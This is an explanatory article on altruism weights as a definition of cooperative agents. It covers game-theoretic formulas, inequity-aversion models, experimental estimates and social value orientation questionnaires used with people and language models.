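# Altruism Weights as a Definition of Cooperative Agents

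## What is an altruism weight?

An altruism weight is a number that measures how much an agent values another agent's payoff relative to its own. An agent with a weight of zero is selfish. An agent with a weight of one cares as much about a dollar for someone else as about a dollar for itself, and an agent with a weight of one half would give up to 50 cents to get someone else a dollar. Economists use these weights to model people who share money with strangers. Social psychologists estimate them from questionnaires, and researchers who train several artificial agents in one environment build them into the rewards the agents learn from.

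The altruism weight also suggests defining an agent as cooperative to the degree that its weight is high. This defines cooperativeness by what the agent wants rather than by what it does on a given occasion. People may cooperate because a contract binds them, they fear retaliation, or they expect a favour in return, but someone with a high altruism weight cooperates because they count the other party's gain as a gain. The definition also puts cooperativeness on a single scale, which an experimenter can try to measure and a programmer can set.

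### One game, before and after

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for every player at every combination of strategies. Here, an agent's *payoff* is what it receives in the game, in money, points or environment reward, before any concern for others is included. Its *utility* is what it maximises once that concern is included. For a selfish agent, the two are the same. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. *Joint welfare* is the sum of all the players' payoffs, which Apt and Schäfer (2011) call social welfare in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*.

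In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium does not maximize the players' joint welfare. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| Original game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
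| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a selfish player defects whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and its joint welfare is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

Now give both players an altruism weight, written α, so that each maximises

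utility = own payoff + α × other's payoff.

Replacing every payoff with the matching utility yields the transformed game.

| Transformed game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3α, 3 + 3α | 5α, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5α | 1 + α, 1 + α |

At α = 0 this is the original matrix. At α = 1 both players maximise joint welfare, so the two numbers in each cell are equal (6, 5, 5 and 2) and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. As α rises from 0 to 1, a player's best choice switches from defecting to cooperating at α = 1/4 if the other player defects, and at α = 2/3 if the other player cooperates.

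The formula counts the other agent's payoff, not its utility, so an agent's utility does not depend on how much the other agent cares about it. Joint welfare is still the sum of the two agents' payoffs in the original matrix. If two agents with α = 1 both cooperate, each has a utility of 6, but their joint welfare is 6, not 12.

The definition can also differ from everyday usage. In a Stag Hunt, a standard coordination game, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone does worse than if he had foraged. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, point out that hunting together is a Nash equilibrium between selfish players. Two selfish hunters who trust each other to turn up will therefore catch the stag, even though neither is a cooperative agent under the altruism-weight definition.

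### Five ways to write the same number

The literature has no standard notation. Some writers make the coefficients on the two payoffs add up to one. Others combine the agent's own payoff with joint welfare, which already includes that payoff. Psychologists often express the weight as an angle. For two players, the common forms convert as follows.

| Utility | Altruism weight α | Value when α = 1/2 | Value when α = 1 |
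|---|---|---|---|
| own + α × other | α | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1 − w) × own + w × other | w / (1 − w) | w = 1/3 | w = 1/2 |
| (1 − γ) × own + γ × joint welfare | γ | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
| own + a × joint welfare | a / (1 + a) | a = 1 | no finite a |
| cos θ × own + sin θ × other | tan θ | θ ≈ 26.6° | θ = 45° |

Each conversion takes one line of algebra. For example, joint welfare is own plus other, so own + a × joint welfare equals (1 + a) × own + a × other. Dividing by 1 + a gives own + [a / (1 + a)] × other. Both forms describe the same preferences, because multiplying or dividing all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number never changes which of two options it prefers. Apt and Schäfer use this argument to prove that four models of altruism from the algorithmic game theory literature are equivalent.

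The prisoner's dilemma makes a quick check. With α = 1/2, a player who faces a cooperator gets a utility of 5 from defecting and 4.5 from cooperating. In the form with w = 1/3 the same two options come out at about 3.33 and 3, and in the form with a = 1 at 10 and 9. The numbers differ, but the second is always nine tenths of the first, so the player defects in each case. (The equivalence concerns preferences and equilibria. A learning algorithm whose steps grow with the size of the reward may well train differently on the version with the larger numbers.)

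Peysakhovich and Lerer use α for the share w in the table, while Apt and Schäfer use it for the coefficient a. An α of 0.5 therefore means an altruism weight of 1 in the first paper and 1/3 in the second.

The forms also differ in range. Adding a larger multiple a of joint welfare to an agent's own payoff moves the altruism weight α closer to one (a = 9 gives 0.9), but α never reaches one because the agent's own payoff always counts one extra time. With the share w, an agent can ignore its own payoff entirely (w = 1), which no finite α can express. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such an agent selfless and mostly avoid it. Their reason is that an agent with w at most 1/2, and so α at most 1, accepts a loss only if the other gains more than it loses, while an agent above that point may give up three dollars to give someone two. This is a good argument for treating α = 1 as the natural maximum.

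The angle covers the widest range of attitudes, including hostility. Psychologists who use the *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a questionnaire with 24 scenarios, distinguish four orientations. Individualists maximise their own outcome (0°, altruism weight α = 0), cooperators maximise the joint outcome (45°, α = 1), altruists maximise the other's outcome (90°), and competitors maximise their own outcome minus the other's (−45°, α = −1).

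### What changes with more than two players

With more than two players, the definition must also specify how to combine the other players' payoffs. The most detailed option gives each agent in a group of n players n − 1 weights, one for every other player, so it can favour some over others. Most models use a single weight, which can multiply either the sum or the average of the others' payoffs.

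A weight of α on the sum is the same thing as a weight of α on each other player. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the average instead. Their agents maximise own payoff + λ/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' payoffs, so in a group of five with λ = 1 each other agent counts for a quarter. They describe λ = 1 as valuing one's own and others' welfare equally, which is right if "others" means the average of the others. But all agents end up with the same utility, and the game becomes fully cooperative, only when everyone has λ = n − 1, which is 4 in a group of five. (When everyone has λ = −1, the utilities cancel out and the game is zero-sum.)

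The gap between the two conventions can be very large. In the public goods game that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, and an organiser multiplies the pot and splits it evenly among all players. If the organiser doubles the pot, a player who pays in one dollar bears the cost in the second column below, and each other player receives the gain in the third. The last two columns give the smallest weight at which paying in is worthwhile.

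| Players | Net cost to the payer | Gain to each other player | Weight needed on each other player | Weight needed on the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 10 | $0.80 | $0.20 | 0.444 | 4 |
| 100 | $0.98 | $0.02 | 0.495 | 49 |

The altruism that the game requires hardly rises with group size and never reaches one half when measured per person (fourth column), but it grows without limit when measured on the average (last column). Both columns describe the same people making the same decision, so someone who read only one of them could misjudge how much group size matters.

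Either convention can be justified. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that with a weight on the sum, an agent in a very large group almost ignores its own reward. For an experiment with five players, they therefore combined the agent's reward with the average of all five players' rewards. Apt and Schäfer trace a formula of this type to Chen and Kempe (2008): (1 − β) × own payoff + β × the average over all n players. This formula is convenient because β = 1 means full cooperation in a group of any size. At β = 1/2, however, the agent gives each other player only 1/(n + 1) of the weight it gives itself. That is a third in a pair, a sixth in a group of five, and about one hundredth in a group of a hundred. In a large group, then, an agent with β = 1/2 is close to selfish towards any one other player, even though the setting sounds half-way to full cooperation.

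Comparing weights across studies requires knowing the number of players and the convention each study uses. The per-person weight is easier to reason with because an agent with α = 1 then maximises joint welfare for any number of players, and the conversions from γ and a stay the same.

### Whose units?

Adding one agent's payoff to another's only makes sense if both are measured in the same unit. Ordinary game theory can do without a common unit. Checking a Nash equilibrium only requires comparing each player's payoffs with that same player's other payoffs, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change the equilibria.

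When players have altruism weights, the units used for each player's payoffs make a great deal of difference. Suppose the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are recorded in dollars and the column player's in dimes, so that Column's 3, 5, 1 and 0 become 30, 50, 10 and 0. For selfish players this is still a prisoner's dilemma with the same equilibrium. But if both players have a weight of one, Column defects when Row cooperates, because 50 + 0 is more than 30 + 3. Row cooperates when Column defects, because 0 + 50 is more than 1 + 10. The players settle on the outcome in which Column gets 50 and Row gets 0, which also has the highest joint welfare when payoffs are added in these mixed units.

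Converting the weights along with the payoffs restores both players' original behavior. Row's weight has to fall from 1 to 1/10, and Column's has to rise from 1 to 10. Only the product of the two weights is independent of the units. Apt and Schäfer prove that their analysis still holds if everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive factor or increased by the same constant, but this result doesn't cover factors that differ between players.

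Measuring payoffs in money gives a common unit, but a weight of one on dollars is not a weight of one on wellbeing if one player is poor and the other rich. For artificial agents, whoever writes the reward functions chooses the unit. Villin and Dimitrakakis confine the intrinsic rewards of all their agents to one common interval. This limits the mismatch but does not rule it out, since one agent's rewards may span the whole interval while another's span only a small part of it.

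The dispute is much older than reinforcement learning. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in a passage reprinted by Levy and Peart (2016), wrote of different minds that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible". Francis Edgeworth took the opposite view in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He took it as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, and proposed measuring them in units of the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive, which he treated as equal for everyone. He argued that people already compare their own pleasures with each other, which raises the same sort of difficulty, and that if other people's feelings are harder to read, an observer can compensate by taking more measurements.

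The reply does not fully answer Jevons, who had noted that if one mind felt everything a thousand times more strongly than another, nobody could ever discover it. More measurements average out errors, but they cannot reveal a constant factor like this, which would change an altruism weight.

### From sympathy to reward functions

Edgeworth needed the common unit because he used the weight to study contracts. In a footnote to the same book, he imagined two parties to a contract who feel some sympathy for each other. One party, whose own utility is P (its payoff, in the terms used here), maximises P + λΠ, where Π is the other party's utility and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The other party does the same with its own coefficient. Edgeworth asked how this affects the contract curve, the set of agreements that the two cannot change without making one of them worse off. Sympathy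 shortens the curve. At its ends one side takes nearly everything, and a sympathetic party would rather give some of it back, so the most lopsided agreements drop out. As the coefficients rise, the curve shrinks to the single agreement with the greatest total utility.

In an appendix to *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth described a person between the egoist, who gives a neighbour's happiness no weight, and the utilitarian, who gives it full weight. For this person, the neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction". Edgeworth expected the fraction to shrink as the social distance between the two people grew, which amounts to a separate weight for each relationship. He thought his contemporaries were mostly impure egoists.

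Social psychologists later treated the weight as something to measure. Jack Sawyer's 1966 altruism scale, as Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it, is the weight a person places on others' welfare relative to their own. Negative values indicate antagonism, zero indicates self-interest, and positive values indicate prosociality. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut contributed the idea of a transformed game. The chapter *Interdependence theory* dates the beginnings of their theory to 1959 and a more comprehensive version to 1978. The later version distinguished a "given" matrix, which holds the outcomes as each person's immediate self-interest would rank them, from an "effective" matrix, which holds the outcomes as the two people see them after considering each other and their relationship. People act on the effective matrix. Adding α times the other's payoff to each entry is one very simple way to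 get from the given matrix to the effective one.

Apt and Schäfer cite work by John Ledyard from 1995 for altruistic versions of games in economics. Computer scientists began using the same formulas in about 2008 to work out how much some concern for others would improve the outcome, usually in traffic routing and the sharing of network costs. Researchers on learning agents then came to the weight from reward shaping, the practice of altering an agent's reward to steer its training. Peysakhovich and Lerer present their prosocial agents as an extension of that practice.

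Sawyer wanted to find out what weight a person already has, whereas Peysakhovich and Lerer choose an agent's weight. They recommend a positive weight in Stag Hunts even to a designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff.

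## What other ways are there of building concern for others into payoffs?

A single altruism weight makes an odd prediction about sharing money. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much of it to pass on to a stranger, who has no say. A dictator with altruism weight α who gives away s dollars has

utility = (10 − s) + α × s = 10 − (1 − α) × s.

If α is below one, every dollar given away lowers the dictator's utility, so the dictator keeps everything. If α is above one, the dictator gives everything away. If α equals one, all splits are equally good, so no value of α makes an even split the single best choice.

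Yet many people split the money evenly. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) cites two dictator experiments. In the one by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something but less than half, and 20% gave half. In the one by Andreoni and Miller, roughly 40% gave nothing, 20% gave something but less than half, and 40% gave half. Practically nobody gave more than half.

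Someone will prefer an even split to any other only if they value a dollar for the other person more than a dollar for themselves when they are ahead, and less when they are behind. The main alternatives to a single weight therefore let the weight depend on who has more.

### Formulas that depend on who is ahead

Fehr and Schmidt's proposal is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes in either direction. For two players,

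utility = own payoff − e × (amount the agent is behind) − g × (amount the agent is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt write α and β for e and g. They assume that g is at least zero and less than one, and that e is at least as large as g, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. In a larger group, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the gaps, but it doesn't care about inequality among the others.

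This formula gives an agent one altruism weight when it is ahead and another when it is behind. An agent who is ahead has utility (1 − g) × own + g × other, so its altruism weight is g/(1 − g). An agent who is behind has utility (1 + e) × own − e × other, so its weight is −e/(1 + e). With g = 0.6 and e = 1, the weight is 1.5 when ahead and −0.5 when behind. Such an agent would give up $1.50 to give a poorer person $1, but would also pay $1 to take $2 away from a richer one.

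Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, keep the extra concern for people who have less but drop the hostility towards people who have more. Leaving aside reactions to how others behave, their formula is

utility = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × joint welfare].

Here k is how much the agent cares about the group as opposed to itself, and δ is the share of that concern that goes to whoever is worst off, who may be the agent. At δ = 0 the formula reduces to a single altruism weight of k. Otherwise, with two players, the weight is k/(1 − kδ) when the agent is ahead and k(1 − δ) when it is behind, and neither is ever negative.

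A competitive or spiteful agent has a negative weight whether it is ahead or behind. It resembles an inequity-averse agent when it is behind, but when it is ahead it wants to widen the gap. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but left them out because including them would hardly change the equilibria of the games they studied.

The table applies the four formulas to the same three allocations, with the agent's own payoff first. The highest utility in each row is in bold.

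| Agent | Keep: $10, $0 | Split: $5, $5 | Grow: $4, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight, α = 0.5 | **10** | 7.5 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, e = 1, g = 0.6 | 4 | **5** | −2 |
| Joint welfare and worst off, k = 0.8, δ = 0.5 | 6 | 7 | **8** |
| Competitive, α = −0.5 | **10** | 2.5 | −1 |

Both the inequity-averse agent and the Charness-Rabin agent prefer an even split to keeping the $10. When the total is fixed, narrowing the gap is the same as raising the lowest payoff, so the usual dictator games don't separate these two motives. The third allocation does, because compared with the even split it costs the agent $1 and gives the other person $5 more, but leaves the agent with less than the other person.

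The forms also lead to different behavior in the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section. An agent with a single weight above 2/3 cooperates whatever the other player does. An inequity-averse agent who faces a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5g from defecting, so it cooperates if g is above 0.4. Against a defector it gets −5e from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it always defects. When two inequity-averse agents with g above 0.4 play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

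### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

To make predictions, Fehr and Schmidt had to assume a distribution of e and g among people, and they chose one that fit the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who accepts less than half gets 1 − 2s less than the proposer. Accepting is therefore worthwhile if s − e(1 − 2s) is at least zero, or equivalently if s is at least e/(1 + 2e). For example, someone with e = 1 refuses any offer below a third.

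They used typical offers and refusals to set e at 0, 0.5 and 1 for 30% of people each, and at 4 for the remaining 10%. They set g at 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. They then compared what these values imply with results from other games. In a typical public goods game with four players, cooperation requires all four to have g above 0.5. The chance of that is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and 73% of real players did contribute nothing in the final round. If players can pay to punish free riders, the same distribution allows full cooperation in 61% of groups, and roughly 80% of real players cooperated fully.

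Because the formula is piecewise linear, it predicts that people in the dictator game give either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data clearly refute this, and they propose a curved penalty for being ahead, which allows gifts between nothing and half.

Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objected that a theory with so many free parameters can predict anything from competitive to cooperative outcomes. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, then used the inequity aversion literature as a case study of why their field needed tighter standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to estimate the distribution of the parameters. They had picked one consistent with the ultimatum data, as a first and "admittedly rather crude" test. They added that some of the theory's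 predictions hold for any parameter values. For example, no proposer should offer more than half in an ultimatum game, but if several proposers compete for one responder, the responder should get everything. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked maintained that neither this reply nor a second one by other economists had disputed any of their factual claims.

Fehr and Schmidt have a good answer to the charge that the theory can predict anything, but in giving it they also concede that their numbers are not measurements. They calculate that an offer of half shows only that the proposer's g is above 0.5, which corresponds to an altruism weight anywhere above one. They chose the value of 0.6, so it would be a mistake to quote the distribution as evidence of how altruistic people are.

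### What the estimates show

Charness and Rabin estimated weights from 29 games played by 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. Two of their games test the idea of a single fixed weight. In both, a person could give up 100 units of money so that another would gain 400, which anyone with a fixed α above 1/4 should do. 73% made the sacrifice when it changed the payoffs (own first) from 700 and 200 to 600 and 600, but only 33% did when it changed them from 600 and 300 to 500 and 700, leaving the giver behind. Some of this difference may come from the participants, since the first game was played in Berkeley and the second in Barcelona.

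Inequity aversion can explain that difference, but it predicts choices poorly in other games. In one, about half of the participants gave up 25 units to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750. This left them behind, and no inequity-averse agent would do it. Charness and Rabin also point to Andreoni and Miller's 2002 experiments, in which many people gave money to others who already had more.

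In one experiment, 36 participants chose between 200 for themselves with 800 for another person, and nothing for either. An agent with e above 1/3 prefers nothing for either. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution puts 70% of people above that threshold, but all 36 participants chose the unequal split. Charness and Rabin suspect that people who refuse such splits in ultimatum games are retaliating against the proposer, not correcting an inequality. Their evidence for this is limited, because only 6 of 58 participants chose nothing for either when the other player had given up an even split to force the same choice.

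Charness and Rabin then fitted several formulas to the 903 decisions made by second movers and by people who decided alone. The best single altruism weight was 0.27 (converted from their share of 0.212). With separate weights, the best values were 0.73 when the decider was ahead and −0.01 when behind, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding a single weight to the selfish formula improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 19 points, and letting the weight depend on who was ahead improved it by another 47. They warn that their choice of games influences the estimates.

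Spite appears in this evidence but is uncommon. In a related experiment, 108 people each received 600 pesetas whatever they did and could set another person's payoff anywhere from 300 to 1,200 pesetas. About 74% chose the maximum, 10% chose exactly 600, and 8% chose less than 600.

Averages like these can hide people with opposite attitudes. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students choose repeatedly between two allocations. They then used a statistical method that sorts people into types while estimating each type's weights, without specifying the types in advance. Three types gave the clearest and most stable classification. The weights below are what an average member of each type would pay to raise the other person's payoff by $1.

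| Type | Share of students | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | about 0 | −0.78 |

No purely selfish type appeared, and simulations indicated that the method would have found one if it existed. The three types also predicted what individuals did in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each person did. One prediction that failed was that students averse to being behind would never repay another player's trust. They did so when the cost was moderate.

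None of these weights is above one. Taken literally, they imply that the average member of every type would keep the whole $10 in a dictator game, so they don't account for the people who split it evenly, though some individuals may well have weights above their type's average. The students also chose between only two options at a time, which makes a taste for compromise harder to detect.

Students may not be typical either. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, about two thirds of whom disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. No such type emerged among the Swiss students. The case against inequity aversion is therefore much stronger for university students than for people in general.

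### Caring about utility instead of payoff

In all of these formulas the agent cares about what others receive. It could instead care about how satisfied they are, including any satisfaction they get from the happiness of others. Suppose that Ann and Ben receive payoffs x₁ and x₂, and that each puts a weight of β on the other's utility:

U₁ = x₁ + βU₂ and U₂ = x₂ + βU₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = (x₁ + βx₂)/(1 − β²). The denominator is the same for every outcome, so Ann behaves exactly like someone with an altruism weight of β on Ben's payoff.

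The two kinds of concern stop being equivalent when a third person, Cara, joins and all three care about one another. A dollar for Ben pleases Ann directly, and it also pleases Cara, which pleases Ann again. Solving the three equations gives an effective altruism weight of β/(1 − β), so β = 0.25 acts like a weight of 1/3. With n people the effective weight is β/(1 − (n − 2)β), so in a group of ten, β = 0.1 acts like a weight of 0.5.

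Concern can also reach people indirectly. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility, Ben puts −0.5 on Cara's, and nobody cares about anyone else. If their own payoffs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, Ann's utility is x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25x₃. She has nothing against Cara, but she would pay up to 25 cents to make Cara lose a dollar, because it would please Ben.

When everyone has the same positive weight, the system breaks down at β = 1/(n − 1). Each round of shared pleasure adds (n − 1)β times as much utility as the round before, so the total is finite only if the rounds get smaller. At the breakdown point, the equations have no solution unless the payoffs happen to sum to zero. Beyond it, they have a solution, but it makes no sense. With three people and β = 0.6, each person's utility falls by 1.25 for every extra dollar they receive. The effective altruism weight α would reach one at the breakdown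 point, so people who care equally about each other's utility can get arbitrarily close to α = 1 but never reach it.

Theodore Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, proved more general conditions under which such a system yields one consistent set of preferences over allocations, in which each person prefers more for everyone. In the linear case with positive weights, the condition is that the rounds of feedback die out. For two people with different weights, this means the product of their weights must be below one.

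In *Games of Love and Hate*, Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra (2020) studied games in which each player's utility depends only on their own action and the other players' utilities. They proved that if the system of utilities is well behaved in a similar sense, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. This holds even if some players hate each other.

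To see why, suppose Ann and Ben each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's utility, and each one's payoff depends only on their own action. In equilibrium, both choose the action with their highest payoff, so no change can raise either payoff. If a change left neither of them worse off, each one's gain in utility could be at most half of the other's, so both gains must be zero.

The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where one player's defection directly lowers the other's payoff. Pareto optimality, which the theorem defines in terms of utilities, does not guarantee the highest joint welfare.

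## How is concern for others measured in people and in language models?

Charness and Rabin estimated altruism weights by fitting formulas to hundreds of choices. Psychologists usually want a quick score for each person, so they use a short questionnaire about dividing money or points with a stranger. The stranger can't respond, so a generous answer can't be an attempt to get a favour in return. The score measures *social value orientation* (SVO), which is how a person prefers to split payoffs between themselves and someone else. It is usually an angle whose tangent is the altruism weight.

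### Three questionnaires

The 24-question ring measure dates from 1984. In each question, the participant chooses between two allocations to themselves and another person. The total they gave themselves and the total they gave the other person are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the direction of that point from the origin is the participant's angle. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) found that only 55% of its participants answered the test consistently.

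The triple dominance measure, from 1997, classifies people as prosocial, individualistic or competitive. Each of its nine questions offers one allocation of each type, such as 480 points each (prosocial), 540 for yourself and 280 for the other person (individualistic), or 480 for yourself and 80 for the other person (competitive). Anyone who picks the same type at least six times goes into that category. Typically 10% or more of people fit none.

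With these payoffs, an agent with a single altruism weight α prefers 480 each to the individualistic option if 200α is more than 60, that is, if α is above 0.3. It prefers the competitive option if α is below −0.3. Its answers therefore show only whether α is below −0.3, between −0.3 and 0.3, or above 0.3.

Murphy and colleagues designed the slider measure to give almost everyone a precise angle from only six questions. Each question shows possible allocations along a line, and people mark the one they like best. The table lists the two ends of each line, with the chooser's own payoff first. The last column gives the altruism weight above which someone with a single weight prefers the end that is better for the other person.

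| Question | Better for the other person | Worse for the other person | Weight needed to prefer the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 85, 15 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 1 |
| 6 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 0.43 |

In question 4, for example, the generous end costs the chooser 35 points and gives the other person 85 more, and 35/85 is about 0.41. The score is

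SVO = arctan[(mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50)],

where both means run over the six questions. Scores below −12.04° count as competitive, scores from there to 22.45° as individualistic, scores up to 57.15° as prosocial, and anything higher as altruistic. Murphy and colleagues put each limit halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. A perfect individualist scores at most 7.82° and someone who maximises the joint payoff scores at least 37.09°, so the limit between them is about 22.45°.

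### What the slider gives for a known weight

An agent with a single altruism weight picks one end of each line unless it is indifferent. With α = 0.5, its six choices are (85, 85), (100, 50), (85, 85), (50, 100), (100, 50) and (85, 85). The means are 84.17 for itself and 75.83 for the other person, so it scores arctan(25.83/34.17), or 37.09°. An agent with α = 0.9 makes the same choices and gets the same score.

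Repeating the calculation for every α gives the following table. The last column shows the weight someone would infer from the tangent of the score.

| True altruism weight | Slider score | Category | Weight inferred from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.26° | Competitive | −0.29 |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualistic | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | Individualistic | 0.14 |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.61° | Prosocial | 0.55 |
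| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | Prosocial | 1.32 |
| Above 2.33 | 61.39° | Altruistic | 1.83 |

Although the slider's scale is continuous, it sorts these agents into seven groups and does not return α. Almost every weight between 0 and 1 leads to one of two scores. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this discussion, an agent facing a cooperator needs a weight above 2/3 to cooperate. The slider gives 37.09° to agents on both sides of that threshold, so this score does not predict whether they will cooperate.

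A completely selfish agent can score anywhere from −7.82° to 7.82°, because its own payoff in question 1 is always 85 and it doesn't care which point it picks there. Murphy and colleagues found that 7.82° was the most common score. Someone who would give up 40 cents to get a stranger a dollar could get this score, but so could someone who is generous only when it costs them nothing.

People also choose points in the middle of the lines, often because they prefer equal payoffs. Murphy and colleagues calculate that someone who always minimises the gap between the two payoffs scores 37.48°, close to the 37.09° of an agent with α = 0.5, so they added nine optional questions to distinguish a preference for equality from a preference for a high joint payoff. Among 79 consistently prosocial participants, the two motives were about equally common.

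A preference for equality probably explains one of the most common human scores, 35°. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses a human sample as a benchmark. In that sample, 15% of people scored 35°, 14% scored 37° and 9% scored 8°, after rounding. No single altruism weight produces 35°, except in an exact tie. But someone gets 34.9° by choosing 75 each in question 5 and a nearly equal 68 and 58 in question 4, and otherwise answering like the agent with α = 0.5. People who answer this way may be the same sort of people who split the money evenly in a dictator game.

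### When the questionnaires disagree

The triple dominance measure and the slider put only about 70% of people in the same category, according to earlier studies cited in *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*. That paper analyses data from 8,021 participants in 31 countries and regions and traces about a third of the disagreement to competitors. The triple dominance measure usually classifies around 10% of people as competitive, while the slider classifies 3% or fewer that way. This is partly because competitors and individualists give different answers only to the slider's first two questions and want the same allocation in the other four.

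The two measures also use different thresholds. On triple dominance questions like the one above, an agent with a weight of −0.35 is a competitor and one with a weight of 0.35 is prosocial, but both are individualists on the slider. The prosocial label therefore refers to slightly different people in different studies.

Careless answers cause another problem. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the slider classifies random responses unevenly. Someone who just marks the middle of all six lines also counts as prosocial. They give themselves 80 on average and the other person 62.5, which produces an angle of 22.6°, just above the limit for that category.

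### Do people's scores last?

Murphy and colleagues tested the slider twice on 46 people, one week apart. The two sets of angles correlated at 0.92, and 89% of people stayed in the same category. Angles from the ring measure correlated at 0.60, but those sessions were two weeks apart. Bakker and Dijkstra, who did not help design the slider, used a longer interval and also found it the most reliable of the three questionnaires.

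A larger study, *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022), found the slider less reliable. It tested 495 members of a representative Dutch panel once a month for six months, and the correlations between any two months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Scores averaged 28.4°, with a standard deviation of 13°. These figures exclude about 14% of responses, which failed a consistency check, so they probably overstate the slider's reliability for an unscreened group.

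Paying participants real money may also affect how consistent their choices are. The Dutch participants divided hypothetical points. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the correlation between two sessions was 0.75 when choices were unpaid and 0.35 when they were paid, but the paid group had just 62 people, too few to settle whether payment matters. Murphy and colleagues got their much higher figure with real payments, although only a few participants, chosen by lottery, received them.

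### Do they predict cooperation?

Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found about the same correlation.

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay their participants and 0.23 in studies that did. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) covered a wider range of games and found a correlation of 0.26 across 248 samples with 42,779 people. Payment made no clear difference in that analysis.

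A correlation of 0.26 is fairly weak and accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. If half of a group had high scores and half of the group cooperated, this correlation would mean that 63% of high scorers cooperated, compared with 37% of low scorers. The results also vary a great deal between studies. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to 0.53.

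Still, none of the other 50 personality traits they examined had a higher correlation. Guilt proneness came second at 0.22, and scales that measure altruism as a personality trait reached only 0.11. The comparison somewhat overstates SVO's advantage, because dividing points with a stranger closely resembles playing a dictator game. Question 5 of the slider is a dictator game in which each person is guaranteed 50 points. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that this resemblance accounts for some of the correlation.

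The correlation between SVO and behavior also depends on the type of game. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.40 in games where people could easily exploit someone else, such as dictator games and social dilemmas (which include the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games). But it was almost zero (−0.03) for how people responded to offers in an ultimatum game. This fits Charness and Rabin's suspicion that people who refuse low offers are retaliating, since a fixed weight on the proposer's payoff gives no reason to retaliate.

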